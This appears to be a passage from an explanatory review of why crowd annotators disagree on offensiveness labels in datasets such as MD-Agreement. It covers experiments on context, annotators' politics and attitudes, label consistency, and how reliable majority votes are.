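Sandri and colleagues next ran the best classifier from *Agreeing to Disagree*, trained on tweets with 5–0 and 4–1 votes, on the split tweets in the dataset's test portion. The scores are micro-averaged F1, which here equals the percentage of tweets on which the classifier matched the majority label. These are the results for seven of the subtypes, averaged over 20 runs.

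| Subtype | Tweets | All | Majority "offensive" | Majority "not offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swearing | 427 | 75.7 | 89.5 | 39.8 |
| Rhetorical question | 60 | 71.8 | 65.8 | 74.5 |
| No context | 183 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 77.1 |
| Personal bias | 729 | 65.0 | 63.4 | 65.9 |
| Sarcasm | 97 | 63.7 | 58.8 | 65.3 |
| Analogy | 62 | 60.6 | 70.5 | 51.8 |
| False assertion | 20 | 53.0 | 37.2 | 65.9 |

The ranking partly reflects how the labels divide within each subtype, so it isn't a clean measure of which causes make tweets hard to classify. Swearing seems the easiest, but the scores imply that about 72% of these tweets had an "offensive" majority, so a program that called all of them offensive would score nearly as high as the classifier. The classifier had evidently learned to treat swear words as offensive, and it got 60% of the harmless swearing wrong. More than 80% of the tweets without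 context had a "not offensive" majority, so calling all of them inoffensive would beat the classifier.

The team also retrained the classifier with tweets on which annotators had split 3–2, adding one category at a time. For test tweets with missing information, adding 127 split tweets of the same kind gave an F1 of 70.84, compared with 70.78 when the training data had no split tweets. For ambiguous tweets, the best score (66.31) came from adding split tweets of every kind and the worst (64.58) from adding only ambiguous ones. For subjective tweets, the differences weren't significant. Sandri and colleagues conclude that developers should consider the type of disagreement before removing split tweets from training data. A gain of 0.06 points is weak support for that conclusion, though it may be right. Training the classifier to predict the agreement level as a second task made no significant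 difference.

### Replacing the labels with random ones

Leonardelli and colleagues tested whether majority labels carry any information for tweets on which annotators split 3–2. Earlier researchers had suggested settling hard cases with a coin toss, which would do no harm if most of these majorities resulted from carelessness.

The team trained a BERT classifier on 900 tweets with 3–2 votes, 300 from each topic, split equally between "offensive" and "not offensive" majorities. They then trained it on the same tweets with random labels. The classifier's F1, averaged over the three topics, was 0.639 with the majority labels. With random labels it was 0.505, about what guessing would achieve if both labels were equally common.

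They repeated the experiment with a classifier already trained on the whole 2018 collection of abusive tweets. This classifier scored 0.667 before training on any MD-Agreement tweets. Training on the 3–2 tweets raised its score to 0.683 with their majority labels and lowered it to 0.576 with random ones. Random labels did less damage when the training data also included 900 unanimous tweets and 900 with 4–1 votes. With that mix, and without the 2018 collection, random labels on the 3–2 tweets reduced F1 from 0.745 to 0.719.

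So the labels carry information, but individual labels may still be wrong. A classifier picks up patterns across hundreds of tweets and can learn from labels that are only somewhat better than chance. If 60% of all potential annotators would call a tweet offensive, a panel of five would still return a "not offensive" majority 32% of the time. Such labels would be useful in bulk even though almost a third of them contradicted the wider crowd.

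The experiment also can't show where the information comes from, because the test labels are majority votes from the same pool of workers. If the workers tended to vote "offensive" whenever they saw a swear word, a classifier that learned this habit would score well even if it was a poor reading of the instructions.

### Asking the same annotator twice

Having the same people label the same texts twice is a more direct test of whether their votes reflect settled opinions. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, recruited US workers on Prolific, another crowdsourcing platform, and gave them 50 texts for each of four tasks. All the texts had caused high disagreement among earlier annotators, and those for the offence task came from MD-Agreement. The workers saw the original instructions and labelled the same texts again two weeks later. Sixteen completed both rounds.

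| Task | Same person, two weeks apart | Two different people |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tweet offensive? | 74.4% | 68.3% |
| Is its sentiment positive, negative or neither? | 69.2% | 63.6% |
| Does one sentence follow from, contradict or leave open another? | 72.6% | 58.6% |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 80.5% | 76.2% |
| All four | 74.2% | 66.7% |

When people labelled the same text twice, they changed their answers about a quarter of the time, and even the most consistent person did so on 18.5% of the texts. On the offence tweets, one person's two answers differed 25.6% of the time, while two different people's answers differed 31.7% of the time. Two people with identical tendencies on each tweet would still have disagreed about 25.6% of the time, because each of them wavered. Only the remaining six points suggest lasting differences between people. The equivalent gap was 14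 points for comparing sentences, a task researchers usually consider more objective.

This wavering is hard to reconcile with the linguist's judgement that subjectivity was the main cause of two-thirds of the split votes, at least if subjectivity means firm personal beliefs. But it need not be carelessness, since a person who finds a tweet borderline may read it attentively both times and still label it differently. The sample was small and the researchers had picked disputed texts, so the figures don't apply to tweets in general.

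Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to separate the causes of disagreement by measuring both each annotator's consistency and the agreement between annotators. When people disagree with each other, the text is probably subjective if each person is consistent; otherwise, it is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the annotation is poor. To check this, two researchers with backgrounds in language processing labelled each text as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their kappa on the offence tweets was only 0.26. Across all four tasks, the labels they agreed on after discussion had no significant relationship with either measure.

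Either the two measures don't separate subjectivity from ambiguity, or experts can't recognise the difference by reading a text. The second possibility would also count against Sandri and colleagues' method.

### Showing annotators the thread

Researchers can test the effect of missing context by supplying it. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had crowd workers judge 8,018 tweets in two rounds, one with the preceding thread and one without. The tweets came from the same 2018 collection that the MD-Agreement team used to train its five classifiers. Workers from the same pool cast three votes per tweet in each round, and the rounds were about three months apart.

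The majority label was "abusive" for 18% of the tweets when annotators saw them without the thread, but for only 10% when they saw the thread. One of the tweets read "I'm fucking hanging up now", followed by a click. In the thread, it is a joking reply to someone who was planning a call, but by itself it looks like the angry end of a phone call. Showing the thread also reduced the correlation between profanity and the "abusive" label from 0.77 to 0.39.

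The linguist classed the swearing tweets in MD-Agreement as subjective, but some annotators may have disagreed about them only because they imagined different conversations around the tweets. If so, the missing-information category is too small.

Menini and colleagues also report that annotators who saw the thread labelled fewer tweets abusive when it was longer (12% with one preceding tweet, 6% with six or more). However, tweets from long threads were also labelled abusive less often when shown alone (14%, compared with 20% for those with one preceding tweet). Showing the thread reduced the share by 56% for long threads and by 42% for those with one preceding tweet, so length seems to explain only part of the gap between 12% and 6%.

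Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, looked at the 1,070 tweets whose majority label changed. Of these changes, 81% were from toxic to not toxic. Random changes of mind should go both ways about equally often, so the imbalance is good evidence that the threads had a real effect. One of the three researchers then judged the reason for each change:

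| Reason for the change | Share |
|---|---|
| The annotators needed the context | 55% |
| The label without context was wrong in any case | 21% |
| The label with context was wrong in any case | 10% |
| The tweet was unclear either way, so both labels were arbitrary | 14% |

By this count, context accounted for the disagreement on about 590 tweets, or 7% of the total. But here too, one reader inferred the reasons from the text.

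Context can make a message seem more toxic as well as less. In *Toxicity Detection* (2020), separate groups of workers judged comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, and the group that saw the context found more of them toxic. The study had only 250 comments, and Anuchitanukul and colleagues put the share of changed labels at 5%, or about a dozen comments. The workers who saw the preceding comment also had to say whether it was more or less toxic than the one they were judging, which may have primed them to notice toxicity. In a follow-up, *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), annotators judged fewer posts toxic when they saw the preceding post, and posts that clearly depended on context were rare.

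Annotators need context more when they must recognise replies that oppose hate. In *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection* (2022), only 26% of the comments that annotators labelled "counter-hate" after reading the preceding comment had the same label when shown alone. Most of the others were labelled neutral when shown alone.

These studies show that context changes majority labels, but not that it makes annotators agree. For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) gave annotators part of the thread from the start, typically around five Reddit comments, and the annotators still disagreed. The researchers reviewed apparent disagreements and found that many were defensible alternative interpretations. However, the task was more complicated than a vote on offensiveness, because annotators had to describe what each comment implied and about whom.

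### Unclear instructions and insufficient data

Sandri and colleagues' taxonomy has no category for unclear instructions, although they mention poor guidelines as a possible cause of disagreement. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) does include unclear task descriptions, alongside differences between annotators, problems in the text and true randomness. Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" only for instructions that don't settle the answer, and "impossibility" for data that don't contain enough information. Their fifth source of disagreement, identity, covers cases where the wrong kind of annotator did the work, such as an AI model in a study of human preferences.

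In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguish ambiguous texts from "polyphonic" ones. An ambiguous text lacks information the reader needs. For instance, a threat to "take this bitch out" could refer to a woman or a dog. A polyphonic text is clear but open to several valid judgements. Their example is "I hate boomers", where people may disagree about whether boomers can be targets of hate speech.

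| Cause | Sandri and colleagues | Harvey and colleagues | Khurana and colleagues | Xu and Jurgens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless vote | sloppy annotation | error | error | annotator factor |
| More than one reading | ambiguity | impossibility | ambiguous input | data factor |
| Absent context | missing information | impossibility | ambiguous input | data factor |
| Unclear instructions | none | ambiguity | task ambiguity | task factor |
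| Differing judgement | subjectivity | subjectivity | polyphonic input | annotator factor |

If the instructions cause the disagreement, a requester can add a rule and collect new votes. A new rule won't help when the tweet lacks information, so the requester must find the thread or drop the tweet. Harvey and colleagues point to evidence that managers often treat all low-agreement labels as errors and refuse to pay the annotators, which is unfair to the annotators and fixes neither problem.

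It isn't always clear whether a disagreement comes from ambiguity or differing judgement. A rule stating whether age groups count as targets of hate speech would settle most votes on "I hate boomers", so the disagreement about that tweet comes partly from a gap in the instructions. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) argues that ambiguity arises from the combination of an item and a set of guidelines, and distinguishes it from difficulty, which an expert can overcome. Asked whether a picture contains a dog, an expert can identify a rare breed but can't know whether the requester wants to count a wax model. Similarly, the swearing tweets are ambiguous under MD-Agreement's instructions, but most of them wouldn't be under OffensEval's rule on profanity, even if nobody changed their mind about whether the tweets offend.

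Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, express the problem as an equation. In its basic form, the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t is:

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

Here μ_j is the true label, β_j is error due to the item's difficulty, ρ_i is the annotator's stable tendency, such as strictness, and σ_ijt is momentary noise. A second version, for tasks such as hate speech detection, allows the true label to differ between annotators. Chew and colleagues tested the framework on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and found evidence of all these sources of variation, including differences in interpretation.

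The equation helps explain why the causes are so hard to separate in MD-Agreement. Both μ_j and β_j belong to the tweet, so researchers can estimate only their sum from the votes, and they need an outside standard to tell a hard tweet from one whose true label is different. Each annotator votes only once on each tweet, so researchers also cannot tell a passing lapse from a settled reaction to that tweet. Such reactions may be important. *Who and What?* (2026), a statistical analysis of variation in hate and offensiveness labels, suggests that much of this variation comes from individual differences on particular texts, more than from the annotators' characteristics or the texts alone.

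## How the topic and the annotator's views affect disagreement

Some reactions to a tweet may depend on its subject. An annotator who accepts a joke about Covid-19 may object to the same tone in a tweet about George Floyd or a candidate they support. MD-Agreement covers three subjects that divided Americans in 2020, but it gives limited evidence of this effect because it has no information about the annotators' opinions and its three sets of tweets differ in more than their subject. Studies that asked annotators about their politics, background and attitudes give stronger evidence.

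### How a topic could affect the votes

Political loyalty is the most obvious way that annotators' views can affect disagreement. In MD-Agreement, three of five annotators called "#DISGUSTING #Democrats terrorize old folks just before #elections2020" offensive. Two of five said the same of a tweet that praised someone for calling Black Lives Matter a cult. Supporters of the two parties would probably disagree about both tweets. Four annotators called a tweet that summed up the election as "Red Rapist v. Blue Racist" offensive, perhaps because it insults both candidates and gives neither side a reason to excuse it.

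People may also disagree about what a word or hashtag implies. For *Detecting East Asian Prejudice on Social Media*, Vidgen, Botelho and colleagues (2020) studied tweets from the first months of the pandemic and hid the hashtags from their annotators, replacing #wuhanflu, for example, with a neutral tag for East Asia and the virus. They feared that a hostile hashtag would make annotators see prejudice in an otherwise harmless tweet. Only 67.5% of the 80 tweets containing #fuckchina received the label "hostility", so even that hashtag was a poor guide to the rest of the message. MD-Agreement's annotators apparently saw the hashtags, so each had to decide whether a hashtag alone could make a tweet offensive.

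A tweet can lose its context within weeks. One MD-Agreement tweet begins "Don't be afraid of Covid. Don't let it dominate your life." President Trump had tweeted those words in October 2020 on leaving hospital, and an annotator who doesn't recognise them will misread the tweet. The instructions for the election tweets mention "the last US Presidential campaign", so the annotators probably judged those tweets after the vote, knowing who had won.

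Finally, some topics may produce more disagreement simply because they attract more offensive tweets, which annotators agree about less. In *From Ground Trust to Truth* (2025), a study of Korean political comments, automated methods flagged fewer comments about defence and foreign affairs than about general politics, the category that includes most discussion of politicians. In the published counts for MD-Agreement, panels split 3–2 on 23% of the tweets with a "not offensive" majority and on 41% of those with an "offensive" majority. If 20% of the tweets on one topic were offensive and 40% on another, these rates would produce 3–2 votes on 26% and 30% of tweets, even if people were no more divided about the second topic.

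### Results by topic in MD-Agreement

Leonardelli and colleagues compared the topics by training BERT on equal numbers of tweets from all three and testing it on each topic separately. They then trained it on tweets from only two topics and tested it on the third. These are the F1 scores for five of the seven mixtures of agreement levels they tried, without the 2018 collection of abusive tweets.

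| Training tweets | BLM, all topics | BLM, other two | Covid, all topics | Covid, other two | Election, all topics | Election, other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.756 | 0.699 | 0.752 | 0.734 | 0.730 | 0.723 |
| 4–1 | 0.745 | 0.681 | 0.724 | 0.720 | 0.734 | 0.631 |
| 3–2 | 0.647 | 0.557 | 0.644 | 0.603 | 0.626 | 0.542 |
| 5–0 and 4–1 | 0.776 | 0.696 | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.732 | 0.742 |
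| All levels | 0.758 | 0.737 | 0.736 | 0.736 | 0.742 | 0.692 |

When the classifier had trained on all three topics, its scores on the easiest and hardest topics differed by at most 0.044. Some of that difference is probably due to chance. The team cut its samples down to equal sizes, which would leave about 300 test tweets per topic if the test portion shrank as much as the training portion. With 300 tweets, a score of 0.75 has a standard error of roughly 0.025.

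The agreement level made a much bigger difference. Training on tweets with a 3–2 vote instead of unanimous ones lowered the score by more than 0.10 on every topic. The agreement level of the test tweets mattered even more. Averaged over the topics, a classifier trained on 5–0 and 4–1 tweets scored 0.860 on unanimous test tweets and 0.574 on 3–2 ones.

Most of what a classifier learned on two topics carried over to the third. Averaged over all seven mixtures, leaving a topic's tweets out of training lowered the score on that topic by 0.064 for Black Lives Matter, 0.039 for the election and 0.017 for Covid. Part of this loss must come from training on a third fewer tweets. Starting from a classifier already trained on the 2018 collection cut the losses to 0.024, 0.016 and 0.007. The order would make sense if the Black Lives Matter tweets had the most distinctive vocabulary, but the individual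 results are erratic. For example, the election score barely fell with unanimous tweets but fell by 0.103 with 4–1 tweets.

These scores measure how well a program can predict the majority label, not how much annotators disagreed about each topic. Leonardelli and colleagues deliberately gave every topic the same mix of 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2 votes, which makes the test of classifiers fair but removes any difference in disagreement between topics. They published no vote counts by topic. However, Wan and Badillo-Urquiola (2023) report in *Dragonfly_captain at SemEval-2023 Task 11*, an entry in that year's competition, that the version of the dataset released in 2023 records each tweet's topic, so anyone with the data can count the votes.

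Even those counts couldn't isolate the effect of topic, because the collection periods and search terms differ. The search terms were mostly politicians' names for the election, and the name of a movement or a disease for the other topics. The topics also overlap, because Covid collection ran through the last weeks of the campaign, when Trump himself had Covid.

The pre-screening also makes it harder to compare topics. The team sampled the three levels of classifier agreement equally for every topic, which made the topics more similar in difficulty. If one topic had far more divisive tweets on Twitter, this sampling would have removed much of that difference from the dataset. The classifiers were also trained on tweets from before the pandemic, so they may have disagreed over unfamiliar words in one topic and over real insults in another.

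To isolate the effect of topic, researchers would need random samples from the same weeks, judged by the same people. Recent datasets have similar problems. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and had three native speakers of each dialect label them for sexism. No annotator judged another dialect's comments, so a difference in agreement between dialects could come from the comments or the annotators. Bazaid and Zubiaga suggest having the communities judge each other's comments. The same approach would work for topics if one panel labelled all of them.

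### Agreement on Covid tweets about East Asia

Vidgen and colleagues measured agreement on a narrower part of the Covid topic. They collected 20,000 tweets from January to March 2020, half of them chosen because they contained a hashtag that at least one annotator considered negative about East Asia. Two annotators, from a team of 26 with at least four weeks' training, put each tweet into one of five categories. They agreed on 78% of tweets, with an average kappa of 0.54.

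| Category | Share of tweets | Average kappa | Range between pairs of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 67.6% | 0.64 | 0.51 to 0.78 |
| Hostility | 19.5% | 0.53 | 0.22 to 0.66 |
| Criticism | 7.2% | 0.27 | 0.14 to 0.41 |
| Discussion of prejudice | 5.1% | 0.46 | 0.14 to 0.65 |
| Counter speech | 0.6% | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.61 |

Annotators had the most trouble with the criticism category. "The CCP hid information relevant to coronavirus" counted as criticism of the Chinese Communist Party, but a tweet saying that hiding it was "just like the CCP" could count as hostility. Rarity alone doesn't explain the low kappa for criticism, because annotators agreed better on discussion of prejudice, which was even rarer. Two experts settled the 4,478 disputed tweets. In 347 cases they chose a category that neither annotator had picked, most often criticism.

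*Stop Asian Hate!* (2021), a study of about 3,000 tweets on anti-Asian hate during the pandemic, reports kappas from 0.41 to 0.49. These are higher than the 0.36 for MD-Agreement as a whole, but the questions differed and the MD-Agreement team had sought out hard tweets. The spread within Vidgen and colleagues' project is more informative because the topic, instructions and training were the same. Kappa for hostility ranged from 0.22 to 0.66 depending on which two people labelled the tweets.

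### Republicans, Democrats and independents

Politics may explain some of these differences. Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, tested this with comments on the YouTube videos of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. In their pilot on Mechanical Turk, 66% of workers were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% independents. They then reserved at least six of the 20 annotator places per comment for each group, and ended up with 267 Democrats, 266 Republicans and 220 independents.

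Workers rated how offensive they found each comment and how offensive they thought members of the other two groups would find it. The researchers call the second judgement *vicarious offence*. They took each group's majority answer as its label for the comment and compared the labels with Cohen's kappa.

The comments came in three sets. For the general set of 1,110, the team ran nine offensive-language classifiers and took equal numbers of comments that nearly all, about half, and hardly any of the classifiers flagged. It also balanced the sample across networks and time periods. The other two sets were 600 comments containing the word "abortion" and 600 containing "gun". The paper describes no similar balancing for these.

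| Labels compared | General | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans' and Democrats' own views | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Democrats' and independents' own views | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents' and Republicans' own views | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Republicans' predictions and Democrats' views | 0.38 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Democrats' predictions and Republicans' views | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
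| Independents' predictions and Democrats' views | 0.46 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Democrats' predictions and independents' views | 0.43 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| Independents' predictions and Republicans' views | 0.35 | 0.15 | −0.03 |
| Republicans' predictions and independents' views | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

On the general comments, Republicans and Democrats agreed least, as one would expect, though the kappas for the three pairs are within 0.09 of each other. Individual votes are noisy, so even two groups of six or seven people from the same party would have a kappa well below 1. Politics therefore accounts for only part of the disagreement.

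Some of the differences do look political. One comment dismissed Covid deaths as "fear-mongering", and Democrats found it offensive but Republicans didn't. Republicans were a little stricter about swearing. They marked 94% of the general comments containing "fuck" as offensive, and Democrats marked 88%.

Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that Republicans were the worst at predicting the other groups' views and also the hardest to predict. But no group was very good at predicting the others. Democrats' predictions of Republicans' views matched those views only slightly better (a kappa of 0.37) than the Democrats' own views did (0.34). Independents' predictions matched Republicans' views slightly less well (0.35) than the Independents' own views did (0.39).

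Agreement fell sharply on the abortion and gun comments, which the researchers take as evidence that sensitive issues make disagreement worse. For abortion this is plausible, because independents and Republicans still agreed with each other at 0.36 and only Democrats differed. Independents and Republicans also agreed, at 0.57, about what Democrats would find offensive, but neither group's predictions matched what Democrats actually said. They seem to have shared a mistaken idea of Democrats. A team of moderators without any Democrats could therefore agree about what Democrats find offensive and still be wrong.

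The gun results are harder to believe. Democrats and independents had agreed at 0.43 on political comments in general, and people of every party can recognise a crude insult. The classifiers have no party affiliation, yet their agreement with all three groups was also much lower, with kappas falling from between 0.17 and 0.23 on the general comments to between −0.02 and 0.11 on those about guns.

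How the comments were selected may explain part of this. The general set was designed to include many clearly offensive or clearly harmless comments, which raise agreement. A keyword search returns whatever people wrote about guns, most of which may be mild. If few of those comments are offensive, the prevalence problem lowers kappa too. A mistake in matching the groups' answers would also produce zeros everywhere. Until someone checks the released votes, the gun figures are weak evidence that politics eliminates agreement.

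### Racial attitudes, dialect and swearing

Political party only roughly predicts what someone will find offensive. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured specific beliefs instead. They had 641 Americans on Mechanical Turk rate the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism. Five posts expressed anti-Black views, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans), and five contained swearing not aimed at any group. Participants then answered questions about their politics, their respect for tradition and their racial attitudes. The questions on racial attitudes came from the Modern Racism Scale, which measures, among other things, denial that racial inequality exists.

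| Annotator's score | Anti-Black posts, rated offensive | African American English, rated racist | Swearing, rated offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | 0.09 | not significant |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.08 (borderline) | 0.17 |
| Traditionalism | −0.21 | not significant | 0.25 |

These are correlations, so −0.51 means that people with more racist beliefs tended to find the anti-Black posts less offensive. Conservatives were more lenient about anti-Black posts but stricter about swearing, so they were not simply strict or lenient annotators. In MD-Agreement, the same conservative might vote "offensive" on "I love this shit! #BlackLivesMatter" and "not offensive" on the tweet about a cult. A panel with several such people would split over both tweets for different reasons.

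The dialect results in this study are weak, since a correlation of 0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, and two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black annotators rated each post. Conservatives again rated posts in African American English as more racist, and also as more offensive, though many of these posts also contained swearing or slurs. Black and white annotators didn't differ significantly on the dialect posts in either study.

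One reason for the strong correlation on anti-Black posts is that some posts resemble items on an attitude scale. One was "I don't get government benefits just for being white", and another asked when white history month was. People who agree with such a statement are unlikely to call it offensive. The association was weaker but in the same direction in the second study, which used a much wider range of posts. Sap and colleagues also asked for personal reactions and gave no definition of offensive language, unlike the MD-Agreement team, so the effects of annotators' views may be weaker in MD-Agreement.

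### The two groups in the Brexit dataset

Being the target of abuse may change how a person reads it. Akhtar, Basile and Patti (2021), in *Whose Opinions Matter?*, had six people label 1,120 English tweets about immigration and Brexit for hate speech and three related qualities. Three of the six were Muslim immigrants in the UK, the kind of people many of the tweets attacked, and the other three were a control group.

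In earlier work, the researchers searched exhaustively for the way of grouping anonymous crowd workers that made their votes look most polarised. Such a search will find groups that look polarised even among people who differ only by chance. Choosing the groups by background before anyone votes avoids this problem.

All six annotators agreed on whether the tweet was hate speech for 69% of the tweets. On some of the others, all three immigrants disagreed with all three members of the control group. Leonardelli and colleagues, in their account of the 2023 competition, report that in every such case the immigrants saw hate speech and the control group didn't. Many of these tweets contained loaded hashtags such as #illegals and #rapists.

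Wan and Badillo-Urquiola ran a t-test on the same votes and also found a large difference between the groups, but they concluded that the *control* group perceived more hate. That is hard to reconcile with the complete splits, which all go the other way. The sign of a t-statistic depends on which group's average is subtracted from the other's, so they may have read the sign backwards.

Their p-value, about 10⁻²⁶, also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it treats thousands of votes from six people as independent. If six people differ in strictness for reasons unrelated to their background, the three strictest will all be immigrants one time in 20. The votes are convincing evidence that these three immigrants saw hate where the other three annotators didn't, but much weaker evidence about Muslim immigrants in general.

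In the competition's dataset of Arabic tweets, a liberal woman, a moderate woman and a conservative man labelled the same tweets for sexism. Wan and Badillo-Urquiola found that the liberal woman, surprisingly, identified much less sexism than the other two, who didn't differ significantly from each other. The researchers warn that one person can't represent a whole group.

Recruiting annotators by background also affects how much disagreement researchers find. Bazaid and Zubiaga initially accepted anyone living in the right country, and some of these people's labels differed markedly from the rest. They then required annotators to be nationals who were born in the country and still lived there. The stricter rule gives a clearer picture of one community but leaves out residents who might have judged the comments differently.

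### From group averages to individual votes

Groups can differ in their average ratings even when most of their members' ratings overlap. In Sap and colleagues' first study, Black participants gave anti-Black posts a mean offensiveness rating of 3.85 out of 5, and white participants gave 3.59. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen Black participant would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen white participant about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Racist beliefs predict ratings better than race does. Of two participants, the one who scored higher on the racist beliefs scale would give the lower rating about 67% of the time.

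Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether demographic groups help predict individual votes. The fallacy in the title is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Using 111,780 votes by 5,002 Americans on the toxicity of online comments, they trained a model to predict how each person would vote. They then added information about the person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random.

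The F1 score for women's votes was 62.23 without group information, 62.25 with their gender and 62.41 with random groups. For men's votes, the scores were 68.00, 67.66 and 67.63. No difference was significant for any of the four attributes.

Background may still matter despite this result. The model had already learned from about 22 votes per person, and those votes may have captured any information that gender or age could add. Orlikowski and colleagues expected background to help more with comments about the annotators' own groups, such as homophobic posts judged by gay annotators. They didn't test politics or racial attitudes.

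*Beyond Demographics* (2025) answers part of the first objection. It describes language models trained on five datasets, including one about offensiveness, to predict how individuals would judge a text. In the test of whether the models had learned general patterns, adding annotators' age, gender, race and education did not improve predictions over using the text alone. When these details did help, they helped mainly with annotators who had a rare combination of them. The models apparently used the combination to identify a particular person, as they might use a name.

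An annotator's background may affect labels only for certain wording, and a single average for each group would then hide the effect. *Who and What?* found that hateful words had more influence on the labels of older annotators. It also found a gender difference that depended on how many people a text named. This difference could be relevant to MD-Agreement's election tweets, many of which name politicians.

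In their survey, Xu and Jurgens cite research in which moral values influenced judgements of offensiveness more than geography or culture did. They add that demographic differences are less consistent in tasks with less social content, such as judging whether two words have similar meanings. A requester who wants to know why panels split over election tweets would probably learn more by asking annotators about their values and politics than about their age and gender. These questions needn't take long. Sap and colleagues cut each attitude scale to a single question for their second study and still found some of the same associations.

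## What a majority label keeps and discards

Three of five annotators called the tweet about German tourists offensive, so its majority label is "offensive". The label keeps a rough estimate of what most people in the annotator pool would say. It discards the size of the majority and who disagreed. Bazaid and Zubiaga had three people judge each of their Arabic comments for sexism. They write that a majority label on a disputed comment "records which side had two votes" and not a fact that a classifier could be expected to recover.

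### The pool and the counting rule

The estimate depends on who is in the pool. A hypothetical tweet might offend 70% of Democrats, 40% of independents and 25% of Republicans. In a pool like the one in Weerasooriya and colleagues' pilot (66% Democrats, 11% independents and 23% Republicans), 56% of people would vote "offensive". In a pool with equal numbers from each group, only 45% would, so the expected majority label would change to "not offensive" even though each group's views stayed the same.

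The share of tweets labelled offensive depends on how many votes the label needs. By majority vote, 31% of the tweets in MD-Agreement are labelled offensive. If one vote were enough, the figure would be 66%, and if all five annotators had to agree, it would be 8%. Of the comments in Bazaid and Zubiaga's dataset, 42% are labelled sexist by majority vote, 58% if one vote is enough, and 24% if all annotators must agree. A platform choosing posts for human review might prefer the one-vote rule, while one that deletes posts automatically has reason to require near-unanimity.

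Some panels don't produce a majority. AfriHate, a collection of posts in African languages that Belay and colleagues used, has four votes on some posts. In five of the languages, its makers settled two–two ties by giving priority to the label "hate". Ties are less of a problem with five votes and two labels, but a longer list of labels can still leave no majority. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) describes 627 tweets that people rated for hate speech on a scale from 1 to 5. On 63% of them, no rating received more than half of the votes.

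With three labels, a majority can also hide what the annotators agreed on. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowd workers labelled each post "hate speech", "offensive" or "normal". The workers disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. On 43% of the disputed posts in the test set, nobody chose "normal", so all three workers thought the post was harmful and disagreed only about whether it was hate speech or offensive.

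### Would a second panel agree?

No one recruited a second panel for MD-Agreement, but its vote counts allow an estimate of how often one would give the same label. Suppose that a certain share of the pool would call each tweet offensive, and that a panel is five people drawn at random from that pool. If the share were the same for every tweet, the number of "offensive" votes would follow the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in five tosses of a biased coin. In the *beta-binomial distribution*, each tweet has its own coin. The biases follow a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two parameters, a and b. The probability of k "offensive" votes is then:

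P(k) = C(5, k) × B(k + a, 5 − k + b) / B(a, b)

Here C(5, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from five, and B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. With a = 0.61 and b = 1.18, the formula comes within 5% of each of the six counts that Leonardelli and colleagues published. The average share is 0.61/(0.61 + 1.18), or 34%. The curve is highest near zero and falls gradually as the share approaches one, with no gap between harmless and offensive tweets. For about 16% of tweets, between 40% and 60% of the pool would vote "offensive".

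The last three columns of this table are estimates from that curve, not results that Leonardelli and colleagues reported.

| "Offensive" votes | Tweets | Tweets by the formula | Share of the pool that would vote "offensive" | Chance that a new panel gives the same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,669 | 3,628 | 9% | 97% |
| 1 | 2,043 | 2,136 | 24% | 86% |
| 2 | 1,673 | 1,646 | 38% | 67% |
| 3 | 1,389 | 1,351 | 53% | 55% |
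| 4 | 1,113 | 1,118 | 68% | 76% |
| 5 | 866 | 874 | 83% | 92% |

The calculation for the fourth column starts by adding a tweet's votes to the two parameters. The tweet about German tourists had three "offensive" votes and two "not offensive", which gives 3.61 and 3.18, so the estimated share is 3.61/6.79, or 53%. With these values as the new a and b, the formula gives a 55% chance of three or more "offensive" votes from another panel.

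A 3–2 vote for "not offensive" is more reliable, at 67%. Most tweets in the dataset don't offend most people, so a narrow "offensive" majority is more likely to be due to chance. Over the whole dataset, a new panel would repeat about 82% of the majority labels: 87% of the "not offensive" ones but only 71% of the "offensive" ones. The labels match the full pool's view somewhat more often, on about 87% of tweets, because a new panel's vote can also differ from that view by chance.

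These figures assume that the second panel comes from the same pool and works under the same instructions and checks, and that its members vote independently. They also depend on the smooth shape of the beta curve. The published counts cover five votes per tweet, but comparing two panels involves ten, so a different curve could fit the same counts and give a somewhat different answer.

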